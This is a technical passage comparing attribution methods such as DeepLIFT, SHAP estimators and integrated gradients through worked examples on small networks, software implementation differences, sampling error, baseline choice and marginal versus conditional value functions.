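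Outside that symmetric case, the methods do disagree on XOR. Take the example (1, 0) with baseline (0, 1). The output is 1 in both cases. Exact SHAP gives (0, 0), because each input has an effect of −1 if it changes first and +1 if it changes last. For Rescale, neither sum inside the ReLUs changes, so the rule has to use the ReLUs' slopes. The first ReLU has a slope of 1 and passes back (1, −1). The second ReLU's input is exactly zero, where the slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. The total is (1, −1) if the slope there is taken to be 0, and (−1, 1) if it is taken to be 1. Averaged over the four baselines, the attributions for the example are (1/4, 1/4) under exact SHAP and RevealCancel, and (1/2, 0) or (0, 1/2) under Rescale.

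The exact scores are limited in a different way, because anyone who knows the output can calculate them without seeing the inputs. At each of the four inputs, each feature's averaged score is half the difference between the output and its mean of 1/2, so it is −1/4 where the output is 0 and +1/4 where the output is 1.

Heurich's master's thesis, *Evaluation of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), used XOR to test attribution methods on a trained network. He drew 10,000 points around the four corners, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and trained a network with one hidden layer of ten units, which reached about 99% accuracy. His ground truth assumes that both inputs deserve equal credit when they are equally far from the threshold of 0.5. If one input is at the threshold, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the other input is irrelevant.

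The thesis compares plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and the information bottleneck, which adds noise to the input and measures how much information the prediction still needs. Heurich set the baseline to (0.5, 0.5) for integrated gradients and occlusion. Away from the thresholds, he measured the correlation between the two inputs' scores, which should be high if they get equal credit:

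| Method | Correlation near the corners |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.949 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.520 |
| Gradient times input | 0.291 |
| Gradient | 0.199 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.582 |

He concluded that occlusion did exceptionally well and integrated gradients did worst, but the ranking varied by measure. The information bottleneck had the smallest difference between the two inputs' scores, and plain gradients had the highest correlation near the thresholds.

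The hand-built XOR network can explain the poor result of integrated gradients. At (0.5, 0.5) its output is 1, and Heurich's trained network also returned 1 there. The output at (1, 0) is 1 too, so completeness requires the two scores to add up to 0, and they can be equal only if both are zero. With the hand-built network we get:

| Example | Integrated gradients | Exact SHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
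| (0, 0) or (1, 1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) or the reverse | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) or the reverse | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Across the four corners, the correlation between the two inputs' scores is −1/3 for integrated gradients and 1 for the other two methods. We should therefore expect a negative correlation from integrated gradients with this baseline, even on a perfect XOR network.

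Heurich tested neither SHAP nor DeepLIFT. Exact SHAP would pass his equal-credit test on the hand-built network. DeepLIFT with Rescale would fail, as integrated gradients does, because the two methods give identical scores on that network. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel would pass because it gives the exact SHAP scores at all four corners. Occlusion passes partly because it is not complete, meaning that its scores need not sum to the change in output. At (1, 0), they sum to 1 even though the output has not changed.

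### What a single score leaves out

With two inputs and one baseline, a feature's exact SHAP score is the average of two numbers: its effect on its own, and its effect once the other input is on. For $x_1$ in the three functions, these are:

| Function and example | Effect on its own | Effect with $x_2$ on | Exact SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum at (5, 3) | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Capped sum at (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
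| XOR at (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Changing the first input from 0 to 1 raises the minimum only if the second input is 1, and raises the capped sum only if the second input is 0. In XOR, the same change raises the output if the second input is 0 and lowers it if the second input is 1. The averages do not show these interactions. At (1, 1), the minimum and the capped sum have identical scores, (1/2, 1/2), although one is AND and the other is OR.

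Even together, a SHAP score and a Shapley interaction value may not distinguish an OR from an AND. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares an OR with both inputs on and an AND with only $x_1$ on, where each input is on half the time in the background data. Learning that $x_1$ is on raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 in the OR and from 0.25 to 0.5 in the AND. If we already know $x_2$, it changes nothing in either function. The effects are therefore 0.25 and 0 in both cases, which gives $x_1$ a marginal SHAP score of 0.125 in both. The Shapley interaction value, which measures how much two features' joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, is also the same, at −0.25.

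Yet the reasons are opposite, because $x_2$ makes $x_1$ unnecessary in the OR but blocks it from having any effect in the AND. Knowing only $x_2$ raises the expected output by 0.25 in the OR and lowers it by 0.25 in the AND. Oh's method uses this change as a third number to label each feature as inactive, standalone, amplified, redundant, gated (blocked by another feature) or reversed.

On fitted models with known mechanisms, the labels were right in 86% to 88% of cases. A rule based only on the feature's own effect and its interaction value never distinguished redundant features from gated ones. Shapley-type methods can still provide the information needed to do so. When Oh added the combined attribution of all the other features to one kind of Shapley interaction value, the best version of that rule reached 88% to 91%.

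Oh then trained random forests on four real datasets and compared pairs of features whose SHAP scores had the same sign and were within 10% of each other. The pairs included only features whose effect size and label confidence passed thresholds that Oh chose, and between 45% and 57% of them had different labels. Features with nearly equal scores therefore often act in different ways. In a model of medical insurance costs, for example, smoking had a large effect on its own, and the extra effect from its interaction with the other features changed sign at a body mass index of 30.

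Another approach, *Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023), gives one score to each group of interacting features instead of dividing their joint effect. The paper's example is $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), where the features are independent and each averages zero. All three Shapley values are 1, even though setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the output by 2 and setting $x_1$ to zero lowers it by only 1. Shapley Sets gives 1 to $x_1$ and 2 to the pair $\{x_2, x_3\}$.

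To find the groups, the algorithm checks whether the effect of changing two sets of features together differs from the sum of their separate effects by more than a tolerance. If so, it splits one of the sets in half and repeats the check until it finds the individual features responsible. The number of checks grows roughly as $d \log d$, compared with the $2^d$ sets in the Shapley formula. A group's score is the change in output when the whole group takes its actual values.

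Sivill and Flach tested this on three functions of seven inputs, with terms such as $2x_2x_3$, $\sin(2x_5 + x_6)$ and the sign of $x_1x_2x_3$. Over 100 random examples, Shapley Sets had an average error of 0 on every function, while exact Shapley values had errors of 0.335, 1.143 and 0.540. However, the ground truth assigns the whole value of a group to each of its members. For $2x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), the "correct" scores are 2 and 2, although the output is 2, so the Shapley values of 1 and 1 count as wrong. The zero errors show that the algorithm found the right groups, while the Shapley errors mainly measure how much credit was split among group members.

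On three real datasets, removing the group that Shapley Sets scored highest also moved the prediction closer to the baseline than removing KernelSHAP's top feature did. On Boston housing prices, the remaining distance was 0.020 for Shapley Sets and 0.046 for KernelSHAP. Sivill and Flach acknowledge that the comparison may favour Shapley Sets, because a group can contain several features.

Grouping works best when a model can be split into a sum of small, separate parts. If the function cannot be split at all, as with $x_1x_2x_3$, the method returns a single score for all the features, which Sivill and Flach concede is not useful as an explanation. The minimum, the capped sum and XOR cannot be split either, so the pair of features gets a single score of 3, 1 and 0 respectively. DeepLIFT and exact SHAP give the same totals, because each total is the change in output from the baseline.

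## How network structure, software and sampling change the scores

The DeepLIFT calculations so far have used one hand-built network per function, and the exact SHAP calculations have used every set of features. But many networks can compute the same function, software may not follow the published rules, and SHAP scores are usually estimated from a sample of feature sets. Each of these can change the scores even if the function, example and baseline stay the same.

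### Two networks for one function

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced integrated gradients, compare two networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

The two networks differ only in whether the 1 is subtracted after or before the ReLU on $x_1$. This changes the sum inside the outer ReLU only when $x_1$ is below 1, and then the sum is never positive in either network, so both outputs are 0. The networks therefore compute the same function. A method is called implementation invariant if it always gives the same scores for networks that compute the same function.

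$f$ and $g$ both output 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). In $f$, the inner ReLUs pass on the full input changes of 3 and 1. The sum inside the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while the output goes from 0 to 1, so the Rescale multiplier is 1/2 and the scores are (1.5, −0.5). In $g$, the inner ReLU on $x_1 - 1$ goes from 0 to 2, so $x_1$ contributes 2 to the sum inside the outer ReLU. That sum and the output both go from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the scores are (2, −1).

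| Method | Scores on $f$ | Scores on $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Exact SHAP | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

Exact SHAP gives the networks the same scores because it uses only their outputs, which are 0 at the baseline, 2 with $x_1$ alone, 0 with $x_2$ alone and 1 with both.

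*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that Rescale is equivalent to applying integrated gradients one layer at a time, which helps explain the difference. As the inputs move in a straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the outer unit in both networks is off for the first half of the path and on for the second half. Integrated gradients therefore gives each input half of its full effect. Rescale handles the outer unit separately and treats the two values entering it as if they changed at a constant rate, which they do in $f$. In $g$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ stays at 0 for the first third of the path, but Rescale treats it as rising steadily from 0 to 2, which would keep the outer unit on for the whole path.

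RevealCancel agrees on this pair, but it is not implementation invariant in general. We can write the capped sum from the donor example as either of two networks:

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr) \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

The two networks give the same output for every input. At (2, 1), both DeepLIFT rules return (2/3, 1/3) on the first network and (1/2, 1/2) on the second, which matches exact SHAP. In the second network, the inner ReLU reaches zero once $x_1$ is 1, so the part of the larger pledge above 1 has no effect on the outer unit. DeepLIFT's proportional split between the donors therefore came partly from the network we chose.

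### Whether a faithful score may depend on structure

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, and that this definition does not mention how the network is built. They add that when a network has more weights than it needs, several settings of the weights can produce the same function, and the random starting point may decide which one training reaches. They consider it undesirable for the explanation to depend on that. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) similarly warns that if a method can give different scores to networks that compute the same function, its scores may carry information about the architecture.

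Combining the two networks into a larger one that computes $f - g$ leads to a stronger objection. The output is always 0, so neither input has any effect, but Rescale subtracts the scores for one network from those for the other and returns (−0.5, 0.5). This violates the dummy property, which requires an input with no effect on the function to score zero. Anyone who read these scores as effects on the output would wrongly conclude that $x_1$ lowered it and $x_2$ raised it.

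However, Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's reasoning process, and two networks can reach the same output by different steps. At $x_1 = 0.5$, the inner unit for $x_1$ is active in $f$ but not in $g$. An engineer who wants to remove unused units would need to know that, but no method based only on outputs could reveal it. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not address "the logic employed by the network".

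This is a good reason to study a network's internal steps, but a weaker reason to let input scores depend on them. A reader who sees only the scores (2, −1) cannot tell which part reflects the function and which part reflects the network's structure. DeepLIFT also computes contributions for the hidden units, which are a more natural place to look for differences in structure. Implementation invariance seems the better requirement for scores meant to show how the inputs changed the output.

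Network structure affects the scores less when the input changes are small. Sarpong and Commey note that Rescale converges to integrated gradients as these changes shrink. For a ReLU network, the two methods agree exactly if no unit switches on or off between the baseline and the example, because every multiplier is then an ordinary slope. The pair above disagrees because the step from (0, 0) to (3, 1) crosses a threshold.

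### When Rescale is the same as gradient times input

Rescale gives the same scores as gradient times input, the simpler method it was meant to improve on, if the network has only ReLUs and no biases and the baseline is zero (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*). Every unit's weighted sum is then zero on the baseline, so if the sum on the example is $z$, the Rescale multiplier is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)/z$. This is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, the same as the ReLU's gradient.

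Integrated gradients agrees as well, because scaling all the inputs of such a network by the same positive number never switches a unit on or off. The slopes are therefore constant along the straight path from zero. Since slopes depend only on the function, any two networks of this kind that compute the same function also get the same Rescale scores. (This assumes that the slopes exist at the example.)

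Without biases, DeepLIFT with Rescale and a zero baseline therefore has no advantage over gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues motivated DeepLIFT with two networks that had biases, 1 in the saturated network and −10 in the threshold unit. A network can compute the minimum of two inputs without a bias, and both methods then give all the credit to the smaller input. The result does not apply to the networks $f$ and $g$, because each contains a bias of −1. Gradient times input returns (3, −1) for both, which adds up to 2 although the output rose by only 1.

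### What the software computes

The code that people run can also differ from the published rule. Lee and colleagues found one such difference while testing the DeepLIFT implementation in Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models.

Their test used a classifier with some irrelevant inputs, which add the same amount to every class's logit (its sum before the softmax) and so never change the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logits and then subtracting each input's mean score across the classes. Captum instead applied a normalisation step only when users explained the softmax outputs, not when they explained the logits.

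Lee and colleagues measured the result by mask error, which penalises credit given to the irrelevant inputs:

| What DeepLIFT explained | Mask error |
|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, Captum's default | 62.9 |
| Logits | 0.991 |
| Logits with normalisation | 0.000 |

The first figure varied widely between the five trials, with a standard deviation of 80.5. On trained networks, the default settings gave an error of only 0.002, so a benchmark that used only trained networks would probably have missed the problem.

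Captum has since partly resolved the discrepancy. As of June 2026, its source code no longer normalises the scores for a softmax layer. Users who explain logits still have to normalise the scores themselves, and explaining the softmax outputs can still give credit to irrelevant inputs.

For example, suppose the logits of two classes are $x_1 + x_3$ and $x_2 + x_3$, the input is (1, 0, 1) and the baseline is zero. The logits are 2 and 1, so the probability of the first class rises from 0.5 to 0.731. Changing $x_3$ does not affect this probability. But for a softmax layer, the code divides the change in probability, 0.231, by the change in that class's logit, 2, and uses the result as a multiplier, so $x_1$ and $x_3$ get about 0.116 each. When the logits are explained instead, $x_3$ gets a score of 1 for both classes. Subtracting each input's mean score across the classes then leaves $x_3$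 with 0 and $x_1$ with 0.5 for the first class.

The DeepLIFT developers' library avoids part of the problem. According to its documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the library explains the logits by default when the network ends in a softmax. The documentation also suggests normalising the logits.

Software also determines which DeepLIFT rule people use. For ReLUs and other one-input functions, Captum supports only Rescale, though its documentation lists RevealCancel as planned for a later release. For operations in which two inputs vary, such as products and minimums, Captum averages each input's effect over the two possible orders, which gives the Shapley values of a two-player game. The SHAP library's DeepExplainer, which computes DeepSHAP scores, also uses Rescale for one-input functions and, according to a comment in its code, treats two-input operations the same way as Captum.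 The R package innsight, by bips-hb, offers both Rescale and RevealCancel.

The rule for products fixes a failure that Ancona and colleagues identified. Their example is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. At (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, the output is 2. If DeepLIFT uses the ordinary slope for the product, each input scores 2, so the scores add up to 4, which violates completeness. Captum's current rule gives each input 1, as exact SHAP does.

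DeepLIFT has different rules for different operations, so its scores can depend on how a programmer writes a formula. Suppose the function is the minimum of $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero for both inputs. If the code calls PyTorch's built-in minimum, Captum's current rule gives (1.5, 1.5). If the code computes $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ instead, Rescale gives (0, 3). A reader who saw only "DeepLIFT, Captum, zero baseline" in a paper could not tell which scores to expect.

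Implementations of DeepLIFT override the usual gradient calculation, but *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a guide from the genomics library tangermeme, warns that they do not do this for every operation. For the operations they miss, they use the ordinary slope instead of the DeepLIFT multiplier. For the threshold unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ at $x = 12$, this would give a score of 12 instead of 2.

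Captum used to apply its rules only to operations defined as separate modules of the network, not to those the code called directly as functions. The current version also covers many common functions, so two versions of the library can give different scores for the same network.

Checking completeness catches some of these errors. Captum can report the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in output, and this difference would be 10 for the faulty threshold unit. But the check cannot distinguish between sets of scores that divide the same total differently. Both (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 3) pass it for the minimum, and so do both sets of Rescale scores for the equivalent networks.

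### Why two SHAP estimators can disagree

KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same values, but they make different kinds of error in a single run, which is usually all a user sees.

Consider a model with three inputs and the output $x_1x_2$, so that $x_3$ is unused. At (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the exact SHAP scores are (1/2, 1/2, 0). Apart from the empty and full sets, KernelSHAP has six sets of features to draw from, all with equal weight. If it draws only three of them, the scores depend on which ones:

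| Sets of features drawn | KernelSHAP scores |
|---|---|
| $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$, $\{1,2\}$ | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| $\{3\}$, $\{1,3\}$, $\{2,3\}$ | (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) |
| All six | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |

In the first sample, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each produce 0 alone but 1 together. No additive formula can match all three outputs, and the closest fit gives 1/3 to each of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to 1, so the remaining 1/3 goes to $x_3$. The second sample produces an error of the same size in the opposite direction.

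Shapley sampling cannot make this mistake, because switching on $x_3$ never changes the output, so $x_3$ scores exactly zero in every order. Sampling errors affect only $x_1$ and $x_2$. With a single random order, whichever of the two comes last gets all the credit, so the scores are (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0).

Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP can both give exact values for an additive function with few model runs. Shapley sampling needs only one feature order, and KernelSHAP's linear approximation fits perfectly once the sample contains enough different feature sets. This is why both had zero error on the weighted sum in XAI-Units, although KernelSHAP did much worse on the Boolean functions. Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's poor results on nonlinear models to its reliance on a linear approximation, but sampling also matters. The same approximation gives exact Shapley values for any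 function if it uses every feature set. When it uses only a sample of them, the result for a nonlinear function depends on which sets KernelSHAP draws.

A fair comparison of the estimators must also account for how many times each one runs the model. Each KernelSHAP sample is a set of features, and evaluating it takes one model run with a single baseline. Each Shapley sampling sample is an ordering of the features, and evaluating it takes about as many runs as there are features. With ten features and 25 samples, KernelSHAP would run the model about 25 times and Shapley sampling about 250 times.

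In their experiments on language models, Lee and colleagues found that Shapley sampling took about ten times as long as the other methods, so they used 100 examples for it instead of 1,000. Its better accuracy in such comparisons may therefore come partly from the extra computation. Images require much more computation. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a single ordering of the pixels in a 100 by 100 image takes 10,000 model runs, compared with 20 to 300 for integrated gradients.

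### Pixels that cannot affect the output

Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, tested SHAP on inputs that could not affect a network's output. In a binary spiking network, each unit either fires or stays silent at each time step. The researchers trained such networks to recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels, using weights of 0 and 1 or of −1, 0 and 1. After training, some pixels had a weight of zero to every hidden unit, which disconnected them from the rest of the network.

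They then ran the SHAP library and counted a pixel as relevant if its score was above a threshold $\delta$ or below $-\delta$. On average, 47% of the pixels that SHAP marked as relevant had no connection to the hidden layer. The share fell as the number of samples increased:

| Samples | Mean computation time | Share of "relevant" pixels with no connection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 seconds | 57.45% |
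| 100,000 | 38.3 seconds | 46.34% |
| 1,000,000 | 173.6 seconds | 36.95% |

Kar and colleagues attribute the errors to the fact that SHAP treats the model as a black box. But exact single-baseline and marginal SHAP also treat it as a black box, and they would give every one of these pixels a score of zero. Switching an unconnected pixel on or off leaves the output unchanged whatever the other pixels are, so its effect is zero in every term of the Shapley formula. (Conditional SHAP can give credit to an unused pixel that is correlated with a used one.)

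Estimation error is a more likely explanation, and the falling percentages support it. With 784 pixels there are about $10^{236}$ possible sets, so even a million samples cover almost none of them. The calculation with $x_1x_2$ shows how a regression on a small sample can give credit to an unused input. But Kar and colleagues do not say which of the SHAP library's estimators they used, so we can't be sure this was the mechanism. Some of their networks also convert the image into spikes at random. If the conversion changed between model runs, the output could vary even when the pixels did not, which would add noise to any estimator.

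The percentages are also hard to interpret because the paper does not give the value of $\delta$. If $\delta$ was close to zero, even tiny errors would count as relevance. A higher threshold might have removed most of the unconnected pixels, though perhaps some connected ones too. The study is good evidence that an input can have a nonzero estimated score even if the model does not use it, but it does not show how large the false scores were compared with the true ones.

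Kar and colleagues propose explaining the output with a minimal sufficient set of pixels instead, the kind of set Marques-Silva and his coauthors use to define relevance. They prove that such a set never includes an unconnected pixel. For three of the networks with weights of 0 and 1, the faster of two search methods took an average of 192 to 491 seconds to find a set, and the sets averaged 98 to 214 pixels.

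Anyone with access to the weights can solve the problem of unconnected pixels with less computation by finding these pixels and leaving them out before estimating SHAP scores. This does not change the exact scores of the remaining pixels, and it leaves fewer features to sample.

DeepLIFT needs no such step, because it multiplies the weights along every route from an input to the output. An unconnected pixel has a weight of zero on every route, so its score is exactly zero. However, DeepLIFT can give nonzero scores to inputs that are connected but have no overall effect. In the network that computes $f - g$, both inputs have nonzero weights, and Rescale gives them −0.5 and 0.5. Exact SHAP gives both inputs zero, and so does Shapley sampling after a single order, because the output never changes.

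## The choice of baseline and the effect of correlated inputs

An unconnected pixel scores zero under exact SHAP because it cannot affect the model's output. An input can also score zero because its value equals the baseline. Suppose a dark-spot detector computes $f = 1 - x$, where $x$ is a pixel's brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A black pixel gives the highest possible output, 1, but it scores zero against the usual all-black baseline.

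### Inputs that match the baseline

Single-baseline SHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all give a feature a score of zero when its actual value equals its baseline value, whatever the model does with that feature. In single-baseline SHAP, switching the feature from its baseline value to its actual value changes nothing. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients multiply by the difference between the two values, which is zero.

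*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) discusses this problem for the common baseline of zero. One proposed fix is the maximum distance baseline, which puts each feature as far from its actual value as its range allows. In the detector, a black pixel would be compared with white and score 1 relative to an output of 0, while a white pixel would be compared with black and score −1 relative to an output of 1. The paper rejects this fix because the baseline changes with the data, which makes the explanations incoherent, and because users can't choose which output to measure from.

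Users sometimes want a feature to score zero. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing a refused loan applicant with a baseline that matches the applicant on every feature that cannot change, such as age. Only features the applicant could change can then receive nonzero scores.

Averaging over a background set helps because few inputs equal every baseline in the set. If half the baselines are black and half are white, the black pixel scores 0 against the first half and 1 against the second, for an average of 1/2. Averaging the scores is better than using the average input as a single baseline. Suppose a patient's risk is $x^2$, where $x$ is the distance of body temperature from normal in standard deviations, so that fever and hypothermia both raise the risk. A patient with a normal temperature scores 0 against the average temperature, but −1 against a background set, because the average risk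 is 1.

If the effect is linear, an input at its average still scores zero. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider this correct, since such an input does not move the output away from its average. The scores also depend on how common each value is. Suppose $f = x_1 + x_2$ and each input is either 1 or 2. If $x_1$ is 2 in 90% of cases and $x_2$ is 2 in 10%, the marginal SHAP scores at (2, 2) are 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi object that this violates symmetry, because the function treats the two inputs alike. Janzing and colleagues reply, on the same grounds, that the rarer value explains more of why the output is unusual. That is convincing if we want to know why this case differs from most others, but not if we want to know how much each input contributes to the sum of 4.

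### Combinations that never occur in the data

Marginal SHAP combines some feature values from the input being explained with others from the background set, which can produce inputs that could never occur. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) describes a dataset with two independent standard normal features and a third that is always their product, $x_3 = x_1x_2$. If we keep $x_1$ and $x_2$ and draw $x_3$ from another row, $x_3$ almost never equals $x_1x_2$. The model was not trained on such inputs, but its outputs on them still affect the scores.

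We can see how much this matters by comparing two models, $f = x_3$ and $g = x_1x_2$. They give the same output for every input that can occur, including (2, 3, 6), where the output is 6:

| Method | Scores for $f = x_3$ | Scores for $g = x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | (0, 0, 6) | (3, 3, 0) |
| Conditional SHAP | (1, 1, 4) | (1, 1, 4) |

Marginal SHAP correctly identifies the inputs each formula uses. Conditional SHAP gives the models the same attributions, because it averages only over inputs that occur, on which the models agree. Knowing $x_3$, or both $x_1$ and $x_2$, fixes the output at 6, while knowing only $x_1$ or only $x_2$ leaves the average at 0. So $x_3$ contributes 6 unless it is revealed last, and its average over the six possible orders is 4. $x_1$ contributes 6 only in the order $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_3$, so its average is 1, as is that of $x_2$.

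We can't tell from the data whether a trained network has learned something closer to $f$ or to $g$. Liu and colleagues warn that a model's outputs may be unreliable on input combinations that rarely occur. People can also exploit this weakness. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate illegally on real data but behave differently on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP uses, so that the explanations make the models look fair.

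DeepLIFT runs the network only on the baseline and the example, never on such mixtures. Its scores still depend on which of the two formulas the network uses. With a baseline of zero, these scores match the marginal SHAP scores in the table if the rule for products averages each factor's effect over the two orders.

### An input that the model does not use

Marginal and conditional SHAP also disagree about a much simpler model, $f = x_1$. Suppose both inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and the example is (1, 1). The model does not use $x_2$, but among cases with $x_2 = 1$, the average of $x_1$ is 0.8. The two value functions are:

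| Known inputs | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

For conditional SHAP, the averages over the two orders are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.8) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.8 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.4$$

Marginal SHAP gives (1, 0). DeepLIFT with a zero baseline also gives (1, 0), because $x_2$ has a weight of zero.

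For other examples, the conditional scores are $(x_1 - 0.4x_2,\; 0.4x_2)$. At (0, 1) the output is 0, which is its average, but the scores are (−0.4, 0.4). If we knew only the high value of $x_2$, we would expect a high output, and learning $x_1$ then brings the expected output back to 0.

Sundararajan and Najmi object to giving $x_2$ any credit because doing so violates the dummy property when that property is applied to the model itself. They tested this on data from 442 diabetes patients, using a linear model that ignored seven of the ten features. Conditional SHAP gave the seven unused features nonzero scores, while single-baseline SHAP gave them zero. Someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude from the conditional scores that it does.

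They also show that estimating the conditional scores directly from a dataset can give every feature an equal score, whatever the model. This happens when no other row shares any of the example's values, because fixing any one feature then leaves only the example itself to average over. For $f = x_1$, the estimate would be (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0.6, 0.4), assuming the average output in the sample is 0. Averaging over similar rows instead of identical ones avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the rows have to be.

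### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal SHAP is right because the inputs to a program cause its output. They distinguish a feature of a person or object from the number someone enters into the program. If we enter $x_2 = 1$ and leave the distribution of $x_1$ unchanged, the average output stays at 0. The conditional average is 0.8 only because cases with a high $x_2$ tend to have a high $x_1$. On this view, Lundberg and Lee were wrong to treat marginal SHAP as an approximation to conditional SHAP, and later attempts to improve the approximation made the scores worse.

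Their experiments add little to this argument. They simulated linear models with three or ten correlated inputs, some with a coefficient of zero, and fitted linear models to smartphone sensor data. Marginal SHAP was closer than conditional SHAP to the correct scores, but they had defined the correct score as each input's coefficient times the input's distance from its mean. That is the formula for marginal SHAP in a linear model, so conditional SHAP could not have been closer.

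The case for conditional SHAP is that a model can depend on a feature indirectly. In redlining, for example, a lender that never asks about race can discriminate by using the applicant's neighbourhood, yet marginal SHAP would give race a score of zero. Chen and colleagues, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show how conditional SHAP can reveal such links. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health survey data from 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, but conditional SHAP gave it credit when they included it in the explanation. They acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis could also identify such a proxy.

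The amount of indirect credit depends on which features we include. Kumar and colleagues consider what happens if we add an exact copy of a feature. In the example with $f = x_1$, adding a copy of $x_2$ changes the conditional scores from (0.6, 0.4) to about (0.47, 0.27, 0.27). The model and the information in the data are unchanged, but the two copies now get more credit together than the only input that the model uses. With $k$ copies of $x_2$ in all, the score of $x_1$ is

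$$\phi_1 = \frac{1}{k+1}\times 1 + \frac{k}{k+1}\times 0.2$$

which falls towards 0.2 as $k$ grows. Two auditors could therefore report different scores for the same model just because one of them listed a redundant feature.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22", because conditional scores require a model of how the features are related, and marginal scores depend on unrealistic inputs. They conclude that Shapley values are generally unsuitable as measures of feature importance.

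Chen and colleagues reply that each version suits a different purpose, citing the loan and gene tests described earlier. They recommend the marginal version for most uses, since people usually want to explain the model. The lasso regression they first used in the gene test tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. When they instead fitted an elastic net, which spreads its weights across correlated genes, marginal SHAP recovered the relevant genes about as well as conditional SHAP had on the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation. But changing the model is not an option for an auditor who has to explain a bank's existing one.

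They also suggest rewriting the model in terms of independent factors, for which marginal and conditional SHAP agree. We then have to choose the factors instead, and we can do this in two ways. If we write $x_2$ as $0.8x_1$ plus an independent remainder, the output depends only on $x_1$, and the scores at (1, 1) are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for the remainder. If we write $x_1$ as $0.8x_2$ plus an independent remainder, the remainder scores 0.2 and $x_2$ scores 0.8. The conditional scores of (0.6, 0.4) are the average of (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.8).

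Knowing which feature affects the other would give us a reason to prefer one of these. Asymmetric Shapley values, proposed by Frye and others, use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders but asks how the output would change if we set a feature in the real world, and it separates direct effects from indirect ones. For our example, the scores of $(x_1, x_2)$ would be:

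| How the inputs are related | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ affects $x_2$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| $x_2$ affects $x_1$ | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Something else affects both | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) |

In the middle row, the causal method would label the whole 0.4 as indirect, since the model doesn't use $x_2$. The two methods disagree in the last two rows, so even complete causal knowledge doesn't determine a single set of scores.

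*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) seeks a compromise between the two versions of the value function, and *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) limits the marginal version to realistic inputs. With such a limit, $x_2$ can again get credit in a model that does not use it, because setting $x_2$ to 1 excludes very low values of $x_1$ when only realistic combinations count.

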